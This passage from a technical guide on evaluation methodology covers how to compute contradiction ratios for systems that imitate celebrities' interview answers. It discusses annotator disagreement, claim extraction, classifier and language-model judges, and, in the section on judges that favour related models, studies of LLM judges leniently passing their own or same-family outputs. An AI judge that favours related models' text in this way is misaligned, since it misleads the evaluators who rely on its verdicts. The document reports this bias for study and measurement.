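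InterviewSim's prompt has no such rule for summaries that contradict themselves. If a summary mistakenly lists both two children and three, a judge could defend any of the three labels for the response "I have three". With the added rule, the label is neutral. "I have five" would still be a contradiction, because it conflicts with both statements. The rule adds only one sentence to the prompt, and it is useful because some conflicts will remain even in carefully prepared summaries.

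### How much people disagree

Even with a good prompt, people will not agree on every label. Researchers usually assume that these disagreements are noise, such as carelessness or misread instructions, and that a majority vote removes it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by having 50 raters judge each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should scatter around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted held-out ratings.

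One cluster of ratings was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, and overall the extra clusters helped to predict the held-back ratings. For one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Collecting more ratings does not resolve this kind of disagreement, because new raters split in the same way.

More context did not reduce disagreement either. In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters the same comparison as two single words, as two sentences, or with a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 with words, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. They call the result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a more detailed fact summary will make people agree about the labels.

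Small panels can also get the majority wrong. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from SNLI and 32% of those from MultiNLI. In one pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. (The researchers picked these pairs because they were contentious. The changes amount to only 4% to 5% of the full development sets.)

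Disagreements between entailment and neutral don't affect the contradiction ratio. The headphones example is one such disagreement. Another appears in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), where the premise is that technological advances come in waves and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and one contradiction.

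Disagreements over whether a statement is neutral or a contradiction change the ratio. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) includes annotators' reasons for how they labelled a statement about desecration against a text that describes a woman as wholesome. One annotator chose contradiction because a wholesome woman "wouldn't desecrate something". Another chose neutral because the text does not mention desecration. The same dispute can arise whenever a fact summary describes someone's character. If a summary calls an actor devoted to his children and the response says he missed a birthday for a film shoot, people will disagree about whether the two conflict.

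Individual annotators also have consistent habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes one who defaults to neutral whenever the meaning is ambiguous and another who leans towards contradiction. The choice of annotator can therefore systematically raise or lower the contradiction ratio.

A rule such as "if uncertain, prefer neutral" settles only some of these cases, because people who disagree are often confident in their labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators relabel each of 225 pairs that were neutral in SNLI. All five agreed on only 105 pairs. Their average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on those pairs, and still 4.7 on pairs where they split three to two. The annotators also judged the same hypotheses against the original photographs instead of the captions. The extra visual detail settled some disagreements and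 created others, but did not clearly reduce disagreement overall.

InterviewSim's annotators agreed fairly well. Two people checked 300 of the judge's labels, and a third had to settle 50 of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for the three labels and 0.85 when entailment and neutral were merged. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators saw the judge's label and explanation before giving their own verdict, and two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

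Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, conclude that models should be evaluated against the full spread of human labels, not a single correct one. That is sensible if the aim is to model how people understand language. A contradiction ratio has the narrower purpose of applying one standard to several systems, so it is reasonable to settle disputed cases by rule. Whether a one-year error counts as a contradiction, or whether "I have a daughter" implies an only child, is partly a matter of convention. A label is then correct only relative to the written rules, so the ratio means little unless the evaluator publishes the prompt that contains them.

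Rules will not settle every case, and the remaining cases can change the contradiction ratio a lot. With Voorhees's two assessors, 15% of the pairs counted as contradictions if one vote was enough, but only 8% if both had to agree. An evaluator can calculate the same two figures from a sample of responses that several people have labelled independently. If two systems' ratios differ by less than the gap between those figures, their ranking may depend on how the evaluator labels the disputed responses.

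## Scoring whole responses or separate claims

InterviewSim's judge gives each response one label, however many statements it contains. The alternative is to split the response into claims, label each claim and combine the labels by a rule. Suppose a system playing Dana Reyes says, "I trained as a nurse, my first album came out in 2012, and I've been vegetarian since 2015." Her fact summary dates the album to 2011 and supports the other two claims. Scoring the whole response gives one contradiction in one response, while scoring each claim gives one contradiction in three claims.

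The share of responses with a contradiction shows how often a reader will come across at least one, while the share of claims that are contradicted shows how far to trust a single statement. The two measures can rank systems differently.

### Atomic facts and triples

Much of the later work on separate claims builds on Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and scored the results in three steps:

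1. A language model broke each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list.
2. Other annotators looked up each fact in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
3. The researchers calculated the percentage of supported facts in each biography and averaged these percentages, leaving out refusals.

The averages were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The researchers scored individual facts because even single sentences were often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system, and checking each biography by hand cost $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version in which a language model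 checks each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages.

FActScore can't produce a contradiction ratio, because its "not supported" label covers both neutral and contradicted claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that 13 each conflicted directly with a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were details Wikipedia didn't mention, such as an actor's charitable donations. Under InterviewSim's rules, those seven would be neutral.

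*REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru et al., 2024) uses one model, the extractor, to turn a response into subject-relation-object triples, such as (Dana Reyes, released first album in, 2012). A second model then compares each triple with the reference and labels it entailment, neutral or contradiction. The researchers preferred triples to short sentences because the boundaries of a short sentence are hard to define. To test the method, they collected 2,100 responses from seven language models, and annotators labelled the roughly 11,000 triples extracted from them, about five per response.

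### Combining the labels

RefChecker has two main ways of combining labels. One is to calculate the share of each response's triples that have each label, and then average the shares over all responses. For contradictions, this gives

(1/n) × Σ (contradicted claims in response i ÷ all claims in response i)

where n is the number of responses with at least one claim. A refusal usually has no claims, so it drops out, and Hu and colleagues report the share of refusals separately. In InterviewSim a refusal normally counts as neutral and lowers the ratio. If 12 of 200 responses are contradictions and 50 are refusals, the ratio is 6% with the refusals and 8% without them.

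The other way is to label the whole response a contradiction if any of its claims is one. A response without contradictions is labeled neutral if any claim is neutral, and entailment otherwise. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of splitting claims for fact-checking, describes the same order of priority. This rule suits an evaluator who wants to label separate claims and still compute InterviewSim's contradiction ratio.

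The two rules can give very different ratios. Suppose two systems each give ten responses, with ten claims in each response. In every response, the first system makes one claim that contradicts the summary. The second system makes ten such claims, all in a single response. The claim-level ratio is 10% for both systems, but the response-level ratio is 100% for the first and 10% for the second.

A variant of the first rule pools the claims from all responses before dividing. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses this method to compare contradiction rates across datasets. Pooling gives long responses more weight. If one response makes a single false claim and another makes nine true ones, the average of their shares of false claims is 50%, but the pooled share is 10%. Evaluators should therefore specify which version of the claim-level ratio they report.

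Two other rules work poorly for facts about people. A majority vote would label Dana's three-claim answer as entailment, because two claims are correct and only the album date is wrong. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) counts an answer as a failure if any claim is contradicted or unverifiable. Nearly every long answer about a person's life would fail under that rule.

### The effect of length

A long response has more chances to contradict the summary than a short one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being a contradiction, and the claims are independent, the chance that a response with k claims contains at least one is

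1 − 0.98^k

This is 5.9% for three claims and 18.3% for ten. A system that makes ten claims per response therefore gets about three times the response-level ratio of one that makes three, even though their claims are equally reliable. The claim-level ratio is 2% for both. InterviewSim's single label has the same problem as the response-level ratio.

Treating errors in separate claims as independent is a reasonable first approximation. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies and checked whether errors came in runs. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no significant effect on later facts. When they put an error into the opening sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the error.

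But their correlation measures each response against its own average, so it doesn't capture differences in accuracy from one person to another. If a system is accurate about one actor but makes many errors about another, the errors cluster in the responses about the second actor, and the share of responses with a contradiction is lower than the formula predicts.

The 2% is also unlikely to stay constant as responses get longer. In the same study, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in biographies of about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the model running out of facts it had learned well. A longer response therefore contains more claims, and those claims are less reliable on average.

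The real interview answers in InterviewSim average 84.5 words. An answer of that length would contain about 19 facts if it had as many facts per word as ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study. Interview answers are less dense than biographies, so the real number is probably lower, but it is still large enough for length to matter. An evaluator who uses a response-level ratio should at least report each system's average response length. Asking every system for the same length would remove most of the problem, but it would also make terse and talkative people sound more alike.

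The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of claims as contradictions, and one contradiction is enough to flag a response, it will flag 9.6% of error-free ten-claim responses. A judge that labels claims therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one that labels whole responses.

### Whether splitting makes labels more accurate

The main argument for splitting is that a judge can overlook one wrong detail among several correct ones. *CREDENCE* describes a model that scored compound claims whole, in which strong support for two parts could outweigh a contradiction in the third. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with statements that should have been split counted as supported on partial evidence.

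Hu and colleagues tested the argument on their 2,100 responses. They had seven judges label whole responses, sentences, sub-sentences (short claims like FActScore's) and triples. For each of the three smaller units, they merged a response's labels into one with the any-contradiction rule. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a rare label such as contradiction counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of it that are correct with the share of its true cases that the judge finds.

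According to the paper, checking triples scored about 10 points higher on average than checking whole responses, and checking sentences scored 5 points higher. Checking sub-sentences scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences. However, the detailed scores show a smaller advantage for triples.

| Judge | Whole response | Sentences | Sub-sentences | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
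| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

The average gain from triples is 7.7 points, and it reaches 9.9 only if Claude 2 is left out. The five trained classifiers gained between 10 and 14 points each, while GPT-4 gained only 2.9. The comparison may favour triples somewhat, because the annotators labelled triples and the correct label for each response presumably came from merging those labels.

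Claude 2 did worse with triples than with whole responses, probably because it often labelled neutral triples as contradictions. It did this with 1,830 of the 2,622 triples that people had labelled neutral. One such mistake is enough to give the whole response the wrong label, and the chance of making one grows with the number of triples.

Other studies also suggest that strong judges gain little from splitting claims into parts. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking atomic facts instead of whole claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split numerical claims into yes/no questions and found that accuracy fell, mainly because some questions led the model into side issues.

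In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into parts raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence, F1 barely changed on that dataset and fell by nearly 7 points on another. A judge that reads the whole fact summary with every claim is closer to the second setup, so there is no reason to assume that splitting would help.

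*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) is the most relevant recent comparison. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, compared answers with a reference, either judging each answer as a whole or first listing and checking its claims. In one test, half the answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. The judges were 96% to 98% accurate when they listed the claims and 93% to 97% accurate when they judged whole answers. The difference was statistically significant for two judges.

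In two further tests, the judges also had to notice when an answer left something out, and listing the claims was worse by about 2 to 16 points. A list of what an answer contains doesn't show what is missing. A contradiction ratio ignores omissions, so the misconception test is the better guide for it, though that test was fairly easy because the correct answers were word-for-word copies of the reference.

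### How extraction fails

An extractor can make mistakes before the judge labels the claims. The most common cause is probably lost context. If Dana says, "People always assume I was born in Bradford," an extractor may produce the claim "Dana was born in Bradford", which the judge correctly labels a contradiction. A claim can also contain a pronoun or phrase that is unclear on its own. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

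Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, show that an extracted claim can be misleading even when it seems complete. In one example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, though the original sentence was true. In another example, a description of Miller as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" becomes "an architect", which could match evidence about a different Miller who designs buildings.

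Their own method, Claimify, tries to prevent such errors in four stages:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and gives each one some of the surrounding text as context.
2. A language model removes sentences and parts of sentences that nobody could verify.
3. The model looks for ambiguous words or grammar. If the question and context don't settle the meaning, it discards the whole sentence.
4. The model splits what remains into claims, with inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

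The researchers compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of these, SAFE and VeriScore, extended FActScore's approach beyond biographies, and VeriScore was designed to extract only verifiable claims. The third, DnD, splits sentences and restores their context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims supported by the answer | Verifiable details captured |
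|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer it was extracted from. A contradiction in such a claim would be the extractor's error, not the system's. With all four methods, lost context still changed the verdict or the evidence behind it for 19% to 22% of claims. That test used web searches, and the risk is probably lower with a fixed fact summary about one person.

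The claim-level ratio also depends on the number of claims, which is its denominator. DnD extracted nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers. If both sets contained the same 100 contradictions, the ratio would be 0.4% with DnD and 1.3% with VeriScore. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be divided until one of the pieces is "California exists". Trivial claims like this are almost never contradictions, so they lower the ratio. Claim-level ratios are therefore comparable only if the same extractor and prompt produced the claims.

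Overlapping claims distort the ratio in the other direction. "I released my first album in Leeds in 2012" might yield "Dana released her first album in 2012" and "Dana released her first album in Leeds in 2012", so one wrong year counts as two contradictions. Hu and colleagues give overlap as one reason sub-sentences did worse than sentences. With the any-contradiction rule, duplicating a real contradiction doesn't change the score, but extra claims still give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a contradiction.

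Claims that an extractor omits are harder to notice. *Peerify* (2026) tested three extractors on peer reviews of scientific papers and found that they recovered only 54% to 76% of the claims in a reference list. If extractors miss contradictions as often as other claims, a response with one contradictory claim has a 24% chance of passing unflagged at 76% recovery. Under the same assumption, the claim-level ratio would stay roughly the same, since its numerator and denominator shrink together.

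Claim extractors leave out some content deliberately. Claimify discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as too ambiguous, depending on the underlying model, and the share could well be higher for loosely worded interview answers. Extractors built for fact-checking also tend to remove opinions, but InterviewSim counts a conflicting opinion as a contradiction. An evaluator can keep opinions by having the extractor rewrite "I love touring" as "Dana says that she loves touring".

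An extractor can also correct an error without anyone noticing. If it knows a celebrity's real birth year, it may write that year in place of the wrong one. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) forbids outside knowledge and requires the extractor to copy claims exactly, even when they are implausible. But an extractor that copies exactly can't replace "it" or "there" with something specific. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* is a reasonable compromise. It requires the extractor to preserve dates, quantities, names, negation and the period a claim refers to, and to add no facts. Adding the question and the full response to the judge's prompt would also help the judge interpret an incomplete claim.

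### Choosing the unit

Whole-response labels work better for short answers. An answer like "In 2011" contains a single claim, so there is nothing to split, and extraction would only separate it from the question that gives it meaning. Whole-response labels are also safer for comparisons with InterviewSim's published ratios, because judging claims one at a time can change the results even under the any-contradiction rule.

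Separate claims are more useful when responses run to several sentences, when some systems write much more than others, or when a developer needs to know which facts a system gets wrong. Sentences are a sensible compromise if the judge is a small model. They need no extractor and keep more context than triples. In RefChecker's comparison, they provided about two-thirds of the average gain.

Cost depends mainly on how the evaluator organises the work. InterviewSim's main comparison has eight systems and 30,355 questions, which gives each judge about 243,000 responses to label. If each response contains ten claims, extracting them in one call and checking each in a separate call takes about 2.7 million calls. Methods that search the web cost even more. Zhao and colleagues measured 49 cents and almost 29 minutes per response for SAFE, against 2 cents and 40 seconds for FActScore. Evaluators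 who have a fact summary don't need to search.

A model can also extract and check claims in a single call, as in Zhang's experiment. Listing the claims in that experiment used slightly fewer tokens than judging whole answers in the misconception test, but up to 61% more when the answers were long lists.

For responses about a paragraph long, a single call of this kind is probably the best option. The judge reads the question, the whole response and the fact summary, then lists each claim with its label and the related summary statement. The evaluator applies the any-contradiction rule to get the response-level ratio, and divides the number of contradictions by the number of claims to get the claim-level ratio. Less context is lost because the judge still sees the full response, and a reviewer can check each contradiction against the related summary statement.

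## Choosing the model that assigns the labels

The judge can be a small classifier trained on natural language inference or a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. Either kind can label whole responses or separate claims. In InterviewSim, switching the judge from one language model to another changed a system's contradiction ratio by up to 14 percentage points, while the best and worst systems were never more than 8 points apart under the same judge.

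### Entailment classifiers

A classifier takes two texts and outputs a probability for each label. Given the summary statement that Dana Reyes's first album came out in 2011 and her response that it came out in 2012, it might output 0.90 for contradiction, 0.07 for neutral and 0.03 for entailment. The evaluator can take the most probable label or set a threshold. Counting only contradictions with a probability above 0.95 would reduce false alarms but miss more real conflicts.

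Most classifiers accept only a few hundred words at once and were trained on pairs of sentences. For a long summary, the evaluator therefore compares the response with one statement at a time, and usually counts a contradiction if any pair produces one. This misses conflicts that depend on two statements, such as Dana's claim to have turned 30 in the year of her first album. False alarms also add up over statements, as they do over claims. With 40 statements and independent mistakes, a 1% false-alarm rate per pair flags 33% of error-free responses.

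Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *FactReasoner* when they compared a classifier with a prompted language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Both judged the same 157 biographies written by ChatGPT against the same Wikipedia passages. The biographies averaged 31 facts each, of which human annotators had marked an average of 20 as supported. The table shows the average number of facts per biography that received each label.

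| Judge | Passages compared with each fact | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Up to three retrieved for that fact | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Classifier | All those retrieved for the biography | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Up to three retrieved for that fact | 13 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All those retrieved for the biography | 19 | 2 | 9 |

When the classifier had more passages to compare, the number of facts it labeled as contradicted rose from 5 to 16 per biography. Only about 11 facts per biography were unsupported, so at least five of those 16 labels were wrong. The language model mainly found support in the extra passages, and its count of supported facts came close to the true number.

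Yet on a separate test of individual pairs, the same classifier detected contradictions fairly accurately and did poorly only on entailments. The two results are compatible because a small error rate per pair becomes large over dozens of pairs. Poor detection of entailment would matter less for a contradiction ratio, which treats entailment and neutral alike, but it hurt results in FactReasoner, which weighs the evidence for and against a fact.

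Suppose one passage supports a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The weight for the fact being true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight for its being false is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that it is true is then

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31

Marinescu and colleagues get 0.32 because they also allow a 1% chance that each passage is wrong. With this method, strong support can outweigh one spurious contradiction. It is most useful when several passages cover the same fact, which is rare in a short fact summary.

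### Prompted language models

A prompted language model reads the question, the response and the whole summary together, then writes a label and an explanation. It can combine Dana's birth year with the date of her album, and it can follow rules about opinions or missing information, which a classifier cannot take as input. If an evaluator also wants a probability, some models provide the one they assigned to the word "contradiction", which Marinescu and colleagues used for Llama. The drawbacks are that a prompted model costs more and its labels can change from one run to the next.

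Classifiers can still do well on some kinds of text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used a small entailment model to link each claim to its evidence. On answers written from retrieved passages, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries it was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, attribute the poor result to paraphrasing. Interview answers are full of paraphrases (a singer who trained as a nurse might say that she "used to do night shifts on a ward"), so they are probably closer to the news summaries.

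The same study tested three language models as judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 when the judges saw the document, and between 0.565 and 0.587 when they did not. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying more made very little difference to accuracy.

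Judges with similar accuracy can produce very different contradiction ratios. Suppose one judge catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 34% of other responses, while a second catches 66% and wrongly flags 10%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.78. If 10% of responses contain a contradiction, the measured ratio is about 40% with the first judge and 16% with the second.

Other benchmarks are less informative for this purpose. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had judges choose the better of two responses to a question or summarisation task with a supporting text. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored only 55% on the 2,000 pairs, but only two of the benchmark's eight parts test faithfulness to the text. The others cover refusals, completeness and conciseness. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026)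 describes a study in which people reviewed both the original hallucination labels and labels from language models, and concludes that fixed labels alone are a limited test. An evaluator will learn more from a few hundred human labels on the actual responses.

### InterviewSim under three judges

Li and colleagues ran their three judges on the same responses from eight systems. The table shows the contradiction ratio for seven of those systems. The rows below the first are calculated from the reported differences between systems, so their last digits may be off by one.

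| Material given to the system | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 7.1% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Short Wikipedia profile | 6.3% | 20.2% | 16.1% |
| Long Wikipedia excerpt | 5.7% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| 100 earlier answers, retrieved for relevance | 6.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| 100 earlier answers, in date order | 6.1% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| 500 earlier answers, in date order | 5.7% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
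| 1,000 earlier answers, in date order | 5.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

The eighth system, a hybrid, was within 0.6 points of retrieval under every judge.

For the name-only system, the exact ratios are 7.10%, 19.88% and 16.27%. Claude labelled nearly three times as many responses "contradiction" as GPT-4o did. The two models disagreed on at least 12.8% of the responses, or about 3,900 of the 30,355, even if Claude flagged everything GPT-4o flagged.

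Some conclusions hold under all three judges. A system with 1,000 earlier answers in date order contradicts the summary less often than one with 100 retrieved answers, by 0.55 points under GPT-4o, 2.41 under Claude and 2.14 under Gemini. Going from 100 to 500 answers in date order also lowers the contradiction ratio under every judge. These six differences are statistically significant, but going from 500 to 1,000 answers makes no significant difference under any judge.

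The benefit of retrieval over the name alone is less certain. It is 5.02 points under Claude and 3.70 under Gemini, both highly significant, but only 0.83 under GPT-4o, which is not significant. Smaller differences under GPT-4o were significant, including the 0.55-point difference above, so the effect of retrieval must vary more from person to person. An evaluator who used only GPT-4o could not conclude that retrieved interviews reduce contradictions, or that they have no effect.

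The judges also disagree about whether a Wikipedia profile helps. In the first version of the InterviewSim paper, which used only GPT-4o, Li and colleagues concluded that the profile improved factual consistency over the name alone. Under Claude the profile raises the ratio slightly, and under Gemini it makes almost no difference. The judges differ more on the long excerpt, which is level with 1,000 interview answers under GPT-4o but about 6 points worse under each of the other judges. A developer who relied on GPT-4o might decide that collecting interviews was not worth the effort.

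The measured effect of retrieval depends on the labeling model mostly for recent interviews. On the 2,794 questions from before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, retrieval lowered the ratio by 5.6 points with GPT-4o's labels, 8.5 with Claude's and 8.0 with Gemini's. On the 27,561 later questions, it lowered the ratio by 4.4 points with Claude's labels and 2.8 with Gemini's, but had essentially no effect with GPT-4o's.

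No fixed correction can convert one judge's ratios into another's, because the gap between judges varies with the text. Claude's ratio exceeds GPT-4o's by 13.9 points for the short Wikipedia profile but by only 6.7 for the 1,000 answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found the same problem in research on whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. Three classification methods gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. A Claude Sonnet judge gave the lowest overall rate, but for two of the models tested it gave a higher rate than the method with the highest overall rate.

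### Why GPT-4o finds fewer contradictions

GPT-4o may apply the prompt's phrase "clear, direct conflict" more literally than the other judges and assign neutral where they assign contradiction. Neither reading is necessarily wrong. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding worked examples of borderline cases to the prompt and rerunning all three judges. If the ratios move much closer together, the wording probably caused much of the difference.

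Another possibility is that GPT-4o misses real contradictions. The human check of InterviewSim's labels found few missed contradictions, but the reviewers had already seen the judge's labels.

If GPT-4o missed the same share of contradictions from every system, its ratios would be lower than Claude's and Gemini's but would fall by the same proportion when a system improved. Retrieval cuts the name-only ratio by 25% under Claude and 23% under Gemini, but by only 12% under GPT-4o. For the 1,000 answers in date order, the cuts are 37%, 36% and 19%. So a uniform miss rate is not enough to explain the results. GPT-4o might miss a larger share of the contradictions from the weaker systems, or some of its flags might be false alarms that occur about equally often with every system.

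The other two judges may also flag too much. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark of judges that look for errors in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors (94.7%) but also flagged 29.6% of the reasoning that contained no planted error, compared with 10.4% for a competing judge. Claude's higher ratio in InterviewSim is therefore not evidence that it is the better judge. The informative responses are those that Claude and Gemini flag but GPT-4o doesn't. People who haven't seen any of the labels can read a few hundred of these to estimate how many are real contradictions.

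### Judges that favour related models

The last explanation is that GPT-4o is lenient toward text from GPT-4.1, since OpenAI made both models. Several recent studies have found that judges favour their own responses or those of related models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the most relevant study because its judges gave yes/no verdicts on single criteria, much as InterviewSim's judge labels single responses. A program could check the criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a test, so the correct verdict was known. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it passed a response that had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models, so a judge that wrongly passes both at the same rate scores 1.

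On the coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8 and GPT-5 scored 20. GPT-5's score is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and it rarely passed failed answers from any model. On the instruction-following tests, most judges scored slightly above 1, but the difference was significant for only two. Results were similar for models from the same family. In a further experiment with medical conversations, criteria that describe a fault were more prone to this bias than criteria that describe a merit. A contradiction label also describes a fault, so it may be similarly vulnerable.

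In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed that same answer. The comparison uses the same answer because a model that writes good answers has a legitimate reason to rank them highly. However, the study measures favouritism toward a judge's own text, and GPT-4o did not write InterviewSim's responses.

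In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor responses from models in their own family. They used four families of open models and never showed a judge its own output. Responses received between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Familiarity seems to explain part of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for predictability. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

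Not every study finds the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three model families. It found no detectable preference among the judges for their own families, and the largest estimated difference was 0.035 standard deviations. Favouritism therefore depends on the models and the task, and an evaluator can't assume it has a standard size.

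If GPT-4o does favour familiar text, this could also explain why its labels show so little benefit from retrieval. GPT-4.1 probably writes in something close to its usual style when the prompt contains only a name. With a hundred of the person's own answers in the prompt, it imitates the person, and the text becomes less typical of an OpenAI model. GPT-4o's leniency would then help the name-only system most and narrow the gap. This is speculative, and the same pattern could arise if GPT-4o simply misses more of the name-only system's errors.

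InterviewSim's data cannot show whether GPT-4o is cautious with all text or lenient only toward text from OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 wrote every response. Either would produce a low ratio. Separating them requires responses to the same questions from another company's model. Suppose GPT-4o's ratio is 9 points below Gemini's on GPT-4.1's responses. If it is also 9 points below on responses from an open model such as Llama, general caution would explain the gap. If it is only 3 points below, the other 6 would suggest leniency toward OpenAI text, although the gap could also narrow because Llama's contradictions are more obvious. Human labels for a sample of both models' responses would help to rule this out.

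### Running the judges and reporting the results

If the fact summary fits in a prompt, a prompted language model is a better default than a classifier. It should come from a different company than the model that wrote the responses. When the systems under test use models from several companies, there may be no good judge from an unrelated company, which is a strong reason to use more than one judge. A classifier can be a useful extra check because anyone can download it and get the same labels years later.

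A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, so the evaluator should record the exact version, not just a name such as "GPT-4o", along with the prompt and settings. It also helps to save every response, label and explanation. If the judge is about to be withdrawn, the evaluator can then run its replacement on the saved responses and measure the difference. Even small shifts can matter. GPT-4o's ratio for the name-only system fell from 7.32% in the first version of the InterviewSim paper to 7.10% in the revision. That change, whatever its cause, is about a quarter of the 0.83-point benefit from retrieval.

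Running the judge several times on a few hundred responses shows how often its labels change. If the evaluator combines the runs, a majority vote is safer than flagging a response whenever any run finds a contradiction. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a response on each run, the chance of at least one flag over three independent runs is 14%, while the chance of two or more is 0.7%. However, repeated runs reveal only random variation, not consistent errors such as always mislabeling the same kind of answer or always relying on the judge's own knowledge over the summary.

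Results from different judges should appear separately. The average of InterviewSim's three name-only ratios is 14.4%, but no judge produced that figure, and it would change if a fourth judge were added. A majority vote across judges is a more defensible addition. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as the individual judges, though some bias remained. The separate ratios are still necessary, because a vote would hide that retrieval has no clear benefit under one judge and a large one under the other two.

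## Computing the contradiction ratio and comparing systems

Once every response has a label, the contradiction ratio is a simple fraction:

CR = |{r ∈ R : ℓ(r) = contradiction}| ÷ |R|

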